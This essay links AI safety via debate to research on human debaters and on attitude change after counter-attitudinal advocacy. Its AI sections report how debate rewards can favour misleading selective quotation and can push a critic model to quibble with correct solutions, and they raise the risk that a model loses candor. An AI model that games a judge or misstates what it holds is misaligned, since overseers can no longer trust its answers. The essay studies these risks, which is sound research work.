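# Arguing an Assigned Side: What Debaters, Lawyers and Attitude Experiments Suggest about AI Debaters

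## Assigned-side arguing and the question it raises about AI debaters

Assigned-side arguing means making the best case for a position chosen by someone else or by chance, whatever the speaker believes. Competitive debaters and lawyers do it regularly, and psychologists have asked volunteers to do it since the 1950s, often to test whether people come to believe what they were told to argue. It now also matters to AI research, because one proposal for supervising advanced AI systems is to train them to win debates, and in several versions the debaters do not choose their side.

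In *Even if you beat me* (2015), an essay about her years in university debating before she became a novelist, Sally Rooney describes how a round begins. Two partners get a topic and a position, sit in a corridor for fifteen minutes, and then start speaking. "You have no say over where you end up," she writes. At twenty-one, a year before she was the top-ranked speaker in Europe, she debated the secession of Republika Srpska from Bosnia and Herzegovina in a quarter-final at the European championships in Belgrade. She knew almost nothing about Bosnia, but her teammate had brought handwritten notes, and the pair spoke confidently enough to reach the semi-final. The audience included Serbian students. Rooney describes what she was doing as "falsifying the history" of a devastating conflict.

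A person who argues an assigned side might come to believe what she says, or she might get used to saying things she does not believe. Both worries also apply to an AI debater.

### How AI debate works

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, which works only if somebody can tell which answers are good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system look for flaws in the answers when questions are too hard for the person checking them. They set this up as a game with five steps.

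1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge, who may know much less than either debater, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each debater more likely to argue in whatever way won.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters raise the passport problem, so the judge does not have to think of it. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. The judge can be a person or a weaker model, and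 the debaters are often copies of one model, so that neither is more capable than the other.

Debate in this form is a training method. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, one can stop after step 2, asking the question and taking the model's answer. There is then no opponent or judge, so it matters a good deal how the debates have affected the model's answers.

Irving and colleagues' original proposal for AI debate does not assign sides. Its section "No one is forced to lie" contrasts AI debaters, who may even agree with each other, with lawyers and competitive debaters. But experimenters need a disagreement to study, and assigning the answers is the easy way to get one. Irving and colleagues themselves suggested assigning sides at random in a game where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, because two honest players would give the same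 answer.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, handed out answers in an actual training run. The questions concerned short stories that the judge could not see, except through passages the debaters quoted. One copy of the model defended the correct answer. The other defended the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the most tempting. The reward for a speech was the confidence the judge would have in that debater's answer when the debate ended. Suppose the debater with the false answer could make any of three speeches:

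| Speech for the false answer | Judge's final confidence in it | Reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the story points the other way | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Makes a fair but thin case | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Quotes selectively and sounds certain | 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The figures are invented, but any judge who can sometimes be fooled will produce the same ordering. Arnesen and colleagues' procedure compared pairs of speeches *for the same side* and made the more convincing one more probable in future. It never compared a speech for the true answer with one for the false answer, so a debater with the false answer could not get a higher reward by giving it up. The opponent is the check on such a debater. If the selective quotation draws a good rebuttal, the judge's confidence drops, and so does the reward. Supporters of debate are counting on this. The reward favors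 a misleading speech only when it still convinces that particular judge after the opponent has answered it.

A newer design doesn't assign the debater an answer, but it keeps much of the incentive to argue one side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study from Google DeepMind, trained one model to play two roles, a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and the solver and critic each earned their share of the votes. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic that confirms a correct solution will therefore probably earn nothing, because all eight votes will go to the solver. If it instead wins two votes by quibbling over the wording of the problem, it earns 0.25. One version of the critic's instructions told it to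 confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training. Late in training it rarely did, and it behaved the same with or without that instruction, so the reward had in effect assigned it the side against the solution.

Other designs give debaters more freedom to choose their side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let one model propose its own answer and let the critic agree or disagree, so neither has to defend a position it takes to be false. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still gives each debater a possible answer to defend, and the goal is to persuade the judge regardless of which answer is correct. Only part of AI debate research therefore assigns sides, and human evidence about assigned sides bears most directly on that part. How well debate training works as supervision is still open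 in one important respect, because debaters also learn to exploit the judge, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out.

### Belief and candor

Two press officers at a chemical firm might both be hired to argue that a product is safe when it is not. One, the zealot, has talked himself into believing it. He is still candid, since he uses the product at home and tells his sister exactly what he tells reporters. The other, the cynic, has read the test results and knows the product is unsafe, but she has given up her candor. For as long as she is paid, she repeats the firm's line to everyone, including the safety inspector, who has a right to the truth.

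Candor here means telling the truth, and disclosing what one must, when speaking for oneself or under a duty to inform. A debate speech does not normally violate candor, because everyone in the room knows that the speaker was assigned the position. In *For Argument's Sake*, Becca Rothfeld recalls high school policy debaters predicting nuclear war at about five hundred words a minute. Neither the speakers nor their opponents believed the predictions, and "belief, we all knew, was beside the point." This kind of advocacy does neither kind of damage. Rooney's Belgrade speech is more awkward, because her listeners knew that she had not picked her side but not which facts she was making up.

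Researching debates did sometimes convince Rothfeld and her teammates, for instance that American hawkishness had caused a number of international disasters, which she still believes. Such a shift in belief need not be a mistake, since an advocate who reads about a question may learn something. Showing that arguing distorts belief therefore requires separating the effect of the role from the effect of the reading.

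Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for AI debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Most debate experiments treat defending the wrong answer as lying, but Carro and colleagues object that a lie also requires the debater to believe the answer is false. A debater that sincerely believed the wrong answer could defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, and debate would lose the asymmetry it depends on.

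The two kinds of damage would also need different remedies. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a plain question after many debates. If its belief has shifted, the answer matches that belief, so a test for dishonesty would find nothing. If it has lost candor, it still holds the right answer internally, and a good enough method of reading its internal states might recover it.

### Measuring a belief

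Many attitude experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a statement on a numbered scale. Ratings are cheap and easy to understand, but people can shade them at no cost, for example to look consistent with a speech they have just given. Paid probability estimates make shading expensive. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, a field study of debating tournaments, asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true and paid them by a scoring rule. A debater who reports a probability of *r* percent wins a cash prize with probability

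$$w = 1 - (R - r/100)^2$$

where *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Take a debater who privately thinks a statement 70% likely. Reporting 70 gives a 79% chance of the prize on average. Reporting 90, to flatter the assigned side, gives 75%, and reporting 100 gives 70%. The honest report is the best one, so a shift in these numbers is better evidence of a shift in belief than a shift in ratings would be.

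These experiments need a working measure of what a language model believes, though they can mostly leave aside the philosophical question of whether it has beliefs in the full human sense. The usual measure is stability. Carro and colleagues asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its stance, which left 145. Other researchers train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell statements the model treats as true from statements it treats as false.

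A model that had learned to give the same convenient falsehood every time would pass a stability test, so stable answers alone cannot separate the zealot from the cynic. Internal measurements might, though a classifier can detect something other than belief, such as what most people would say.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Suppose a survey found that lawyers who defend tobacco companies think smoking is less dangerous than lawyers who sue those companies do. The work may have changed their minds, but it is at least as likely that people who worry about smoking avoid defending tobacco companies. Schwardmann and colleagues say the key difficulty in studying advocates outside the laboratory is that private views and persuasive goals can each influence the other.

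Assigning sides by lottery removes this problem. The people arguing for a motion and those arguing against it then hold the same views on average before they learn their sides, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. A gap in their views that opens afterwards comes from the side they drew. This is why economists are interested in debating tournaments, and why studies of practicing lawyers need more caution.

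Even when sides are assigned at random, a gap between proposers and opposers does not show which group moved, or whether both did. It also does not show whether debating makes people less candid in general, because both groups have been debating. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to debate or not to debate, which is much more to ask of someone than fifteen minutes' preparation for the other side.

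Studies of this kind use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a standardized effect, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. For example, if debaters assigned to propose a motion give a fact that favors it an average probability of 55%, those assigned to oppose it give 50%, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, then *d* is 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If answers are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen proposer gives a higher figure than a randomly chosen opposer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a *d* of 0.8, this rises to about 71%. Schwardmann and colleagues' tournament effects were around a quarter of a standard deviation on two of their three measures. An effect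 of that size is hard to see in any one person but can still matter across a large group.

### Why look at human advocates at all

Language models learn most of what they do from human writing, which includes many examples of people arguing for positions and then describing what they think. Arnesen and colleagues also trained their model directly on transcripts of debates between people, along with debates generated by another model, before rewarding it for winning. If human advocates have characteristic habits, a model could pick them up before it is rewarded for winning.

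Human and AI debaters also have similar tasks. Under the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams learn the motion and their position fifteen minutes before the start, and win by being persuasive about what their side has to prove. Judges must set aside specialist knowledge and imagine an intelligent voter with no settled view on the topic. An assigned-side AI debate also has informed advocates argue the sides they are given before a less informed judge. Although Irving and colleagues insisted that AI debaters may choose their answers, they thought existing human debates were a useful analogy, especially legal argument.

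The plainest reason for doubt is how training works. A person who has just argued for something goes on thinking about it. She remembers her better arguments, notices that they clash with what she said last month, and perhaps explains to herself why she sounded so sure. A model in training doesn't reflect on the debate afterwards. The judge's verdict is turned into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that speeches like the successful ones become more probable. The model carries nothing into the next debate except the effects of those adjustments. They might change only how it talks when it is debating, or they might also change its answers to plain questions, by a route that has no counterpart in a person.

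## Experiments on people who argue against their own view

Psychologists use the term "counter-attitudinal advocacy" for arguing in favor of a position one rejects. In an early experiment, published by Irving Janis and Bert King in 1954, some participants improvised a talk in favor of a view they disagreed with, while others only listened. The improvisers moved further towards the view. In a follow-up two years later, improvisers also moved further than people who read out a prepared speech and concentrated on delivering it well. Janis and King thought that people who have to make up a speech rehearse the case, think of new arguments for it, and so convince themselves. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith described both studies and called the evidence for that explanation "not altogether conclusive".

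The difference between improvising and reciting matters because people arguing an assigned side may do either, like a debater with fifteen minutes to prepare or a spokesman with a script. But comparing improvisers with listeners cannot show how much improvising changes attitudes relative to never hearing the case. The advantage of improvising may also depend on the topic. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* reports that improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did only when the issue was important.

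### One dollar or twenty

Leon Festinger had recently proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when they hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their attitudes. He also proposed that they could relieve it by changing the attitude. A large payment gives a person a good reason for having said something false. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore predicted that people would change their minds more after a small payment than after a large one.

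Seventy-one male Stanford students each spent half an hour putting twelve spools on a tray and taking them off again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told most of them that an assistant usually described the tasks to the next participant as enjoyable and exciting, but could not come that day. He asked them to do it instead, offering some 1 dollar and others 20 dollars (more than 200 dollars today). The next participant was really a student working for the researchers. When she mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, most of the men assured her that it was very interesting.

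An interviewer who did not know how much each man had been paid then asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from -5 to +5. The men thought the interview belonged to a separate survey of psychology experiments, so they had less reason to keep up the story they had just told.

| Group | Started | Dropped from the analysis | Average enjoyment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told no story, got no payment | 20 | 0 | -0.45 |
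| Told the story for 1 dollar | 27 | 7 | +1.35 |
| Told the story for 20 dollars | 24 | 4 | -0.05 |

Festinger and Carlsmith's test statistics imply a standardized effect (*d*) of about 0.8 between the 1-dollar men and those who told no story, and about 0.7 between the 1-dollar and 20-dollar men. The researchers also recorded the conversations to check whether the 1-dollar men had changed their minds more because they argued harder. Raters who did not know what each man was paid scored the 20-dollar men slightly higher on every dimension, including how convincing they were.

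Festinger and Carlsmith left eleven men out of the analysis. Five suspected the purpose of the payment, three refused the job, and two told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it. The last asked for her phone number so that he could explain everything later. Men like these were probably the least likely to decide that the tasks were enjoyable, and seven of the eleven came from the 1-dollar group. If those seven had rated the tasks as the unpaid men did, the group's average would have been about 0.9 instead of 1.35, a smaller but still visible effect.

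The experiment also differs from a debate because the men were lying to the woman, who appeared to take what they said as an honest report. A tournament audience knows that debaters are arguing sides they were assigned.

### Why choice replaced payment

The effect of payment was hard to isolate. In an earlier study by Herbert Kelman, people offered a larger reward also changed their opinions less, but more of them complied, so the groups were no longer comparable. Someone who would argue for ten dollars but not for one would be only in the ten-dollar group, and may well be harder to persuade. Payment might also affect how much effort people put into a speech, which is why Festinger and Carlsmith needed their recordings.

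Researchers began to vary how free people felt to refuse. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, recounts how dissonance theorists came to regard choice as necessary for the effect and as what separated their theory from its competitors. The chapter cites Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967) for the new procedure. Under "high choice" instructions, the experimenter reminds people that taking part is voluntary. Under "low choice" instructions, he just tells them to start. The theory predicts more attitude change under high choice, because people who felt free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Psychologists use the term *induced compliance* for experiments that lead people to speak or write against their own attitude and then measure that attitude.

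The labels can mislead readers interested in debaters, because even under high choice the experimenter picks the side, and the participant's only choice is whether to do the task.

In a typical experiment, published in 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper studied thirty students who opposed an alcohol ban on their campus. Ten wrote an essay for the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, ten wrote one for it because the experimenter told them to, and ten freely wrote one against it. Croyle and Cooper had asked for the students' attitudes one to three weeks earlier, so they could measure change directly. The attitudes of the students who had freely argued for the ban changed most. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues calculate the effect as *d* = 2.40 in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024).

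That is an enormous effect. If attitude changes follow a normal distribution, a random student from the high-choice group would have moved more than a random student from the comparison groups about 95% of the time. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance experiments found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51, which are fairly large for social psychology. Part of the problem is that the groups are small. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference passes the usual 5% test of significance only if *d* in the sample is above about 0.94, so experiments that small can produce significant results only when the measured effect is big. If the true effect is modest, the experiments that happen to overestimate it get published and the others tend not to.

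### The tuition-fee replication

Vaidis and colleagues modeled a much larger experiment on Croyle and Cooper's. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The journal approved their design and main analyses before they collected data, so they could not later pick whichever comparison looked best. They planned for a 95% chance of detecting all the effects they sought, even if choice had an effect of only 0.20.

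The researchers first tested fifteen possible university policies, looking for one that students disliked, thought important and would rather argue against. Nearly all the laboratories used a tuition fee increase, but a Norwegian one used harder exams and an Iranian one used classes at six in the morning. In 37 laboratories, students gave their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week before the experiment.

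In the laboratory, each student sat at a computer and read that a university committee was considering a substantial fee increase. The committee wanted arguments on both sides, already had enough against, and now needed arguments in favor, whatever the writer personally thought. It would base its decision on the arguments that students sent. This is fairly close to assigned-side arguing as debaters know it, since the supposed audience knew that the writers had not chosen their side. The students then followed one of three sets of instructions:

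- **Free to refuse.** The experimenter said that the task was voluntary and "completely up to you", asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a consent form to sign. The student then wrote arguments for higher fees.
- **Told to write.** The experimenter told the student to begin, and the student wrote arguments for higher fees.
- **Neutral essay.** The experimenter gave the same reminder that the task was voluntary, but the student wrote about other topics that a future committee should look into.

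The neutral essay improved on the original design, in which Croyle and Cooper's comparison group argued for their own view. Doing that might have strengthened their view and exaggerated the difference between the groups. Everyone wrote up to three short paragraphs in no more than five minutes, then rated their agreement with the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose and those who would not be at the university the following year, since the fees would not affect them. They also dropped one laboratory that had lost more than half its participants. That left 3,822 people, of whom 2,724 had also answered the earlier survey.

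| Average | Free to refuse | Told to write | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy, weeks before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support straight after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, for those who answered both times | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

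Students whom the experimenter reminded of their freedom felt much freer to decline (*d* = 0.77 between the two groups who argued for the policy), but this made no difference to their attitudes. Straight after writing, students who were free to refuse supported the policy slightly less than those who were simply told to write (*d* = -0.03, 95% confidence interval -0.10 to 0.04). The effect of choice was 0.02 when measured as change since the earlier survey. These results rule out an effect of 0.5, let alone 2.40, for this version of the experiment.

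Freely arguing for the policy made students more favorable to it than freely writing about something else. The effect was *d* = 0.26 for attitudes measured afterwards and *d* = 0.31 for change from the earlier survey. The shift was about half a point on the nine-point scale.

Buttlar and colleagues describe the essay writers as having shifted by about one point on a nine-point scale, but arguing for the policy accounts for only about half of that. The neutral writers shifted by nearly half a point without arguing for it, perhaps because reading that a committee was seriously considering higher fees made the idea seem less outrageous, or because students answer differently in a laboratory than in an online survey. The essay writers also remained firmly opposed to higher fees, averaging 2.6 on a scale with a midpoint of 5.

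The results hardly depend on the method of analysis. Averaging four questions about the policy instead of using one gives an effect of 0.25 for the essay and none for choice. Results differed between laboratories by no more than chance could plausibly produce, even though some teams had years of experience with dissonance experiments and others had none.

Removing students who refused the task or slipped in arguments for their own side, as earlier researchers usually did, also makes little difference. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in the main analysis because stubborn people are both more likely to disobey and less likely to change their minds, so excluding them could inflate the apparent attitude change. The exclusion would indeed have been uneven, removing 11% of the essay writers who were free to refuse but only 6% of those who were ordered to write. It raises the apparent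 effect of choice on attitude change from 0.02 to 0.05, and could distort the result much more in a small experiment with more refusals.

### Discomfort without the expected role

Arguing against their own view did bother the students. Those who freely argued for the policy reported more discomfort (*d* = 0.22) and a good deal more inner conflict (*d* = 0.58) than the neutral writers. Students who were ordered to argue for it felt just as bad as those who could have refused.

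If this discomfort changed the students' attitudes, those who felt it most should have changed most, and the gap in attitudes between essay writers and neutral writers should have been smaller among students who felt equally uncomfortable. Vaidis and colleagues found instead that, among students who freely argued for the policy, the more uncomfortable and conflicted ones supported it less. Adjusting for discomfort also widened the gap from 0.46 to 0.51 points, and adjusting for conflict widened it to 0.63.

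This counts against the idea that people change their minds to relieve a bad feeling, but does not refute it. Students rated their feelings after rating the policy, so those who had already relieved their discomfort by changing their minds may have remembered less of it. Strong opponents of higher fees would also have found the essay more unpleasant and been harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern. Vaidis and colleagues had not designed the experiment to settle this, and dissonance theorists disagree about what the relationship between discomfort and attitude change should look like.

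### The dispute over choice

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, longtime dissonance researchers, argued in a commentary that the experiment had not properly tested the effect of choice. Students who were simply told to write still rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, close to the midpoint. If they felt moderately free, they should also have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes as the others did. Their discomfort ratings fit this account. The commentators found that low-choice participants in a selection of earlier experiments had felt less free than these students did.

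Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*, using 61 earlier studies that had measured how free people felt. Low-choice participants in the replication did feel freer than usual, but nine of the earlier studies had recorded even higher ratings, and their researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Sleegers and colleagues also argue that experiments in this field have generally been too small to trust.

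A better reason to doubt the objection is that the two groups did differ in how free they felt, by two points out of nine. If attitudes change more as people feel freer, that difference should have had some visible effect on attitudes among nearly 2,800 essay writers. The objection holds only if choice matters once it passes some threshold, and both groups had already passed it. Some dissonance theorists have believed roughly that, while others have assumed a gradual relationship, and Sleegers and colleagues note that the field never settled the question. They concede that the high ratings justify some skepticism about their result.

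The commentary also offered other explanations:

| Objection | Reply by Sleegers and colleagues |
|---|---|
| During the pandemic, students may have blamed their discomfort on masks and COVID rather than on the essay. | That should have wiped out the effect of writing the essay as well, and it did not. |
| An experimenter in one training video seemed nervous, which could have had the same result. | Many different experimenters ran the study, and some had produced dissonance effects before. |
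| The essays were too long. | Students had five minutes at most, and Croyle and Cooper had also asked for several arguments. |
| A short task before the essay made the topic feel less important. | It came first in every group. If a small chore can abolish the effect, the effect would hardly ever occur in daily life. |

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the replication's data using how free each student reported feeling instead of the instructions each had received. They found that students who argued for the unpopular policy shifted their attitudes toward it only if they reported high freedom of choice. They see this as evidence that the original theory was right and that the instructions are a poor way to make people feel they have a choice.

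These feelings of freedom were not randomly assigned. Given identical instructions, a student who is furious about fees may feel cornered by the task and not budge, while one who has never thought much about fees may find it harmless and shift half a point. Their answers would show a link between felt freedom and attitude change even if freedom had no effect. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the reanalysis found a link in the opposite direction among the neutral writers, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain. The students also rated the policy before reporting how free they had felt, so a student who had warmed to it may have remembered the essay as more voluntary. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it suggests that freedom had no effect.

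This assessment would change if the earlier experiments were, together, strong enough to outweigh the replication. Sleegers and colleagues looked for such experiments and found 104 studies, spanning more than fifty years, that had varied choice and used an essay of this kind. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and the largest had 70. None had registered its analysis in advance. With 13 or 14 people per group, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.8 to count as significant, and an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.26 only about one time in ten. One of the meta-analyses found an average effect of 0.81, which is about what one would expect if mostly significant results were published, even if the real effect were much smaller.

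The debate is still open. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, for example, describes a plan to use the replication data from 18 countries to test whether the effects depend on culture and on how people define themselves. For now, though, there is little evidence that choice has a large effect.

The dispute matters less for people who argue assigned sides than for dissonance theory, since both camps accept that the essay writers' attitudes shifted. A debater who draws her side by lot most resembles the students who were told to write. Those students moved half a point further than the neutral writers, as did the students who were free to refuse. If Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones are right, the shift might disappear in someone who felt she had no choice at all, but few debaters are in that position, because they agreed to take part even if they did not agree to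 the side. Arguing against one's own view appears to move attitudes a little, whether or not one felt free to refuse.

It is harder to say how much of that small change is a change in belief, since a student can adjust her rating to match the essay she has just written. Festinger and Carlsmith tried to guard against this by having a separate interviewer ask the questions. In the replication, students gave their ratings on the same computer immediately after the essay, and nothing rewarded an accurate answer.

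### How long the change lasts

These experiments also cannot distinguish a half-point shift that fades within hours from one that lasts for years, because they measured attitudes almost immediately. Vaidis and colleagues asked about the policy as soon as participants finished the essay, and they note that most dissonance experiments have also had no delay. Festinger and Carlsmith's interviews began minutes after the men had talked to the woman.

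Following the same people for longer is difficult because the experimenter explains the deception at the end of a session, and the students learn that their arguments were for a study. Their attitudes a month later would reflect that explanation as well as the essay. A researcher would have to postpone the explanation or use a setting in which people argue for real and no deception is needed.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of repetition. The students argued once, for five minutes at most, about a policy they had good reason to oppose. A university debater argues dozens of motions a year and often takes opposite sides of similar questions, so small shifts in attitude might cancel out. A lawyer who represents only landlords, or only tenants, argues the same side for decades. If each case shifted the lawyer's views slightly and the shifts lasted, they could add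 up to a large change, but a single essay cannot show whether such shifts last.

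## Rival explanations of why arguing changes belief

Psychologists have four main explanations of why people move towards a position after arguing for it, and these differ on what must happen before the change. If discomfort causes it, a speaker who feels at ease with the task should keep her old opinion. If thinking up arguments causes it, she may change her mind whether or not she feels at ease, but a spokesman who reads out a script should not change his.

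### Four explanations and what they require

Festinger called two thoughts dissonant if, taken by themselves, the opposite of one follows from the other. "I have just argued for higher fees" clashes with "I think higher fees are a bad idea". The clash is unpleasant, and since the speaker can't take back the speech, the attitude is easier to change. An order or a large payment weakens the clash because it gives the speaker a reason for the speech.

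Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that discomfort isn't needed to explain the change in attitude. In his self-perception theory, people partly work out their own attitudes by noticing what they do, much as they would work out a stranger's. When a person's inner signals are weak or ambiguous, Bem wrote, "the individual is functionally in the same position as an outside observer" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975, *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*). A student with no firm opinion hears herself defending higher fees and concludes that she must be somewhat in favor of them. She would not conclude this about a stranger who was ordered to defend them or paid 20 dollars to do so, so self-perception theory predicts the same effects of choice and payment as dissonance theory.

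Janis favored the explanation of biased argument search, which he called "biased scanning". A person who has to make a case looks mainly for arguments on her own side, then judges the question by what she has found without correcting for the one-sided search. Her belief can change without discomfort and whether or not she chose the task, but she has to think of the arguments herself. Janis and his colleagues also expected larger payments to produce more attitude change, because a well-paid speaker would search harder, whereas dissonance theory predicts that larger payments produce less.

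Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, give an evolutionary explanation, strategic self-deception. They argue that people came to deceive themselves because it helped them deceive others. A conscious liar may look nervous, and lying takes mental effort. Someone who believes her own case avoids both problems, and others may punish her less if they discover the case was false. On this account, her belief can shift before she has said anything, as soon as she knows she will have to convince somebody.

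| Explanation | Felt discomfort | Free choice | Audience | Thinking up arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Required | Required in the usual version | Not required | Not required |
| Self-perception | Not required | Required, or the speech reveals nothing | Not required | Not required |
| Biased argument search | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Strategic self-deception | Not required | Not required | Required, or at least expected | Not required |

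The evolutionary theory does not strictly require an audience. A tendency that evolved because it helped people persuade each other might also operate when someone writes an essay that nobody will read. In their working paper *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) make this point about their own experiment, which tested a stricter claim than the theory needs.

### One-sided search in numbers

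Suppose that Amara has to propose a ban on cars in city centers, and starts out thinking it equally likely that a ban would do more good than harm or the reverse. Her belief is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that she is right divided by the probability that she is wrong. Even odds are 0 on this scale, and independent arguments simply add to or subtract from the total. She finds five arguments for the ban and three against, each worth 0.2:

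$$5 \times 0.2 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.4, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.60$$

She now thinks the ban is 60% likely to do more good than harm. But suppose she spent fifty minutes looking for arguments in favor and thirty looking for arguments against, and found one every ten minutes in both cases. If she had divided her time equally, she would have found four on each side and stayed at 50%. She found two more arguments in favor only because she spent longer looking for them, so the difference is not evidence about the ban.

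Her opponent, who divides his time the other way, ends up at 40%. They are now 20 points apart, although they started from the same view and neither misjudged any argument.

Some shifts in belief remain after correcting for unequal search time. Suppose Amara had found five arguments in favor in the same fifty minutes, but only one against in the same thirty. Without the correction, she would end up at 69%. At those rates, forty minutes on each side would have turned up four arguments in favor and, on average, 1.3 against, which gives 63%. Most of her shift would then be learning, and about six points of it would be a mistake. To tell the two apart in a real debater, a researcher would need to know both what she found and how she searched.

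### Discomfort or self-observation

Dissonance and self-perception theories are hard to test against each other because they make the same predictions about choice and payment. In the early 1970s, two teams tried to do so by reminding people of their original opinions. In both studies, students who favored student control of the university curriculum wrote essays against it. Snyder and Ebbesen asked some of them to think about their own view before writing, while Ross and Shulman reminded some, after writing, of what they had said a week earlier. A reminder should make the conflict between opinion and essay more obvious, so dissonance theory seems to predict more attitude change. It also gives the writer a clear internal cue to their original opinion, so self-perception theory seems to predict less.

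Snyder and Ebbesen's results fitted self-perception better, and Ross and Shulman's fitted dissonance. Greenwald argued that neither result could show which theory was right, because each theory could just as well have predicted the opposite. Dissonance might have less effect on an opinion that is fresh in the mind, because such an opinion may be harder to change. And an observer who sees a priest, long known for opposing abortion, carrying a pro-abortion sign may infer that the priest has become an unusually strong supporter. Greenwald thought no attitude data could decide between the theories, although physiological evidence might at least test dissonance.

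*Attitude change and attitude attribution* (Calder, Ross and Insko, 1973) also tested Bem's comparison with an outside observer directly. It paired each participant in a version of the dull-task experiment with an observer, who watched and then guessed how much the participant had enjoyed the task. The observers' guesses followed the effects of payment closely, as Bem would expect. But they thought that people who had spoken by choice enjoyed the task least. If people judge themselves as observers do, speaking freely should have made them like the task less, which is the reverse of what self-perception predicts.

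Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, tested the discomfort explanation by giving people something else to blame for their discomfort. Seventy-seven male first-year students took a placebo pill, supposedly for a separate experiment. Some expected it to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and the rest expected no side effects. They then wrote essays against their own view, under high-choice or low-choice instructions. Among those who expected no side effects, the high-choice writers changed their attitudes more, as usual. This difference almost vanished among those who expected the pill to make them tense, and grew among those who expected it to relax them. Presumably, students who felt tense after taking a supposedly relaxing pill concluded that the essay had upset them a lot.

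Self-perception cannot easily explain this pattern, since taking a pill is no evidence of whether the writer meant what she wrote. But the 77 students were split into six groups of about thirteen, so the effect of choice has to differ between two pills by about 1.1 standard deviations to pass the usual significance test. The result also requires that being free to refuse affects attitudes, because that is the effect the pill is supposed to remove. Vaidis and colleagues looked for this effect in thousands of students and did not find it.

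Physiological recordings support dissonance theory's claim that freely arguing against one's own view causes arousal. In the second experiment in *Dissonance arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983), thirty men wrote essays while the researchers measured their skin's electrical conductivity, which rises briefly when a person becomes aroused and sweats slightly. Those who had freely written against their own view showed more of these rises than the others did, but their attitudes did not change. Perhaps they blamed the recording equipment for how they felt, as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed the pill. If so, dissonance theory is compatible with arousal whether or not attitudes change, and this is the kind of flexibility that bothered Greenwald.

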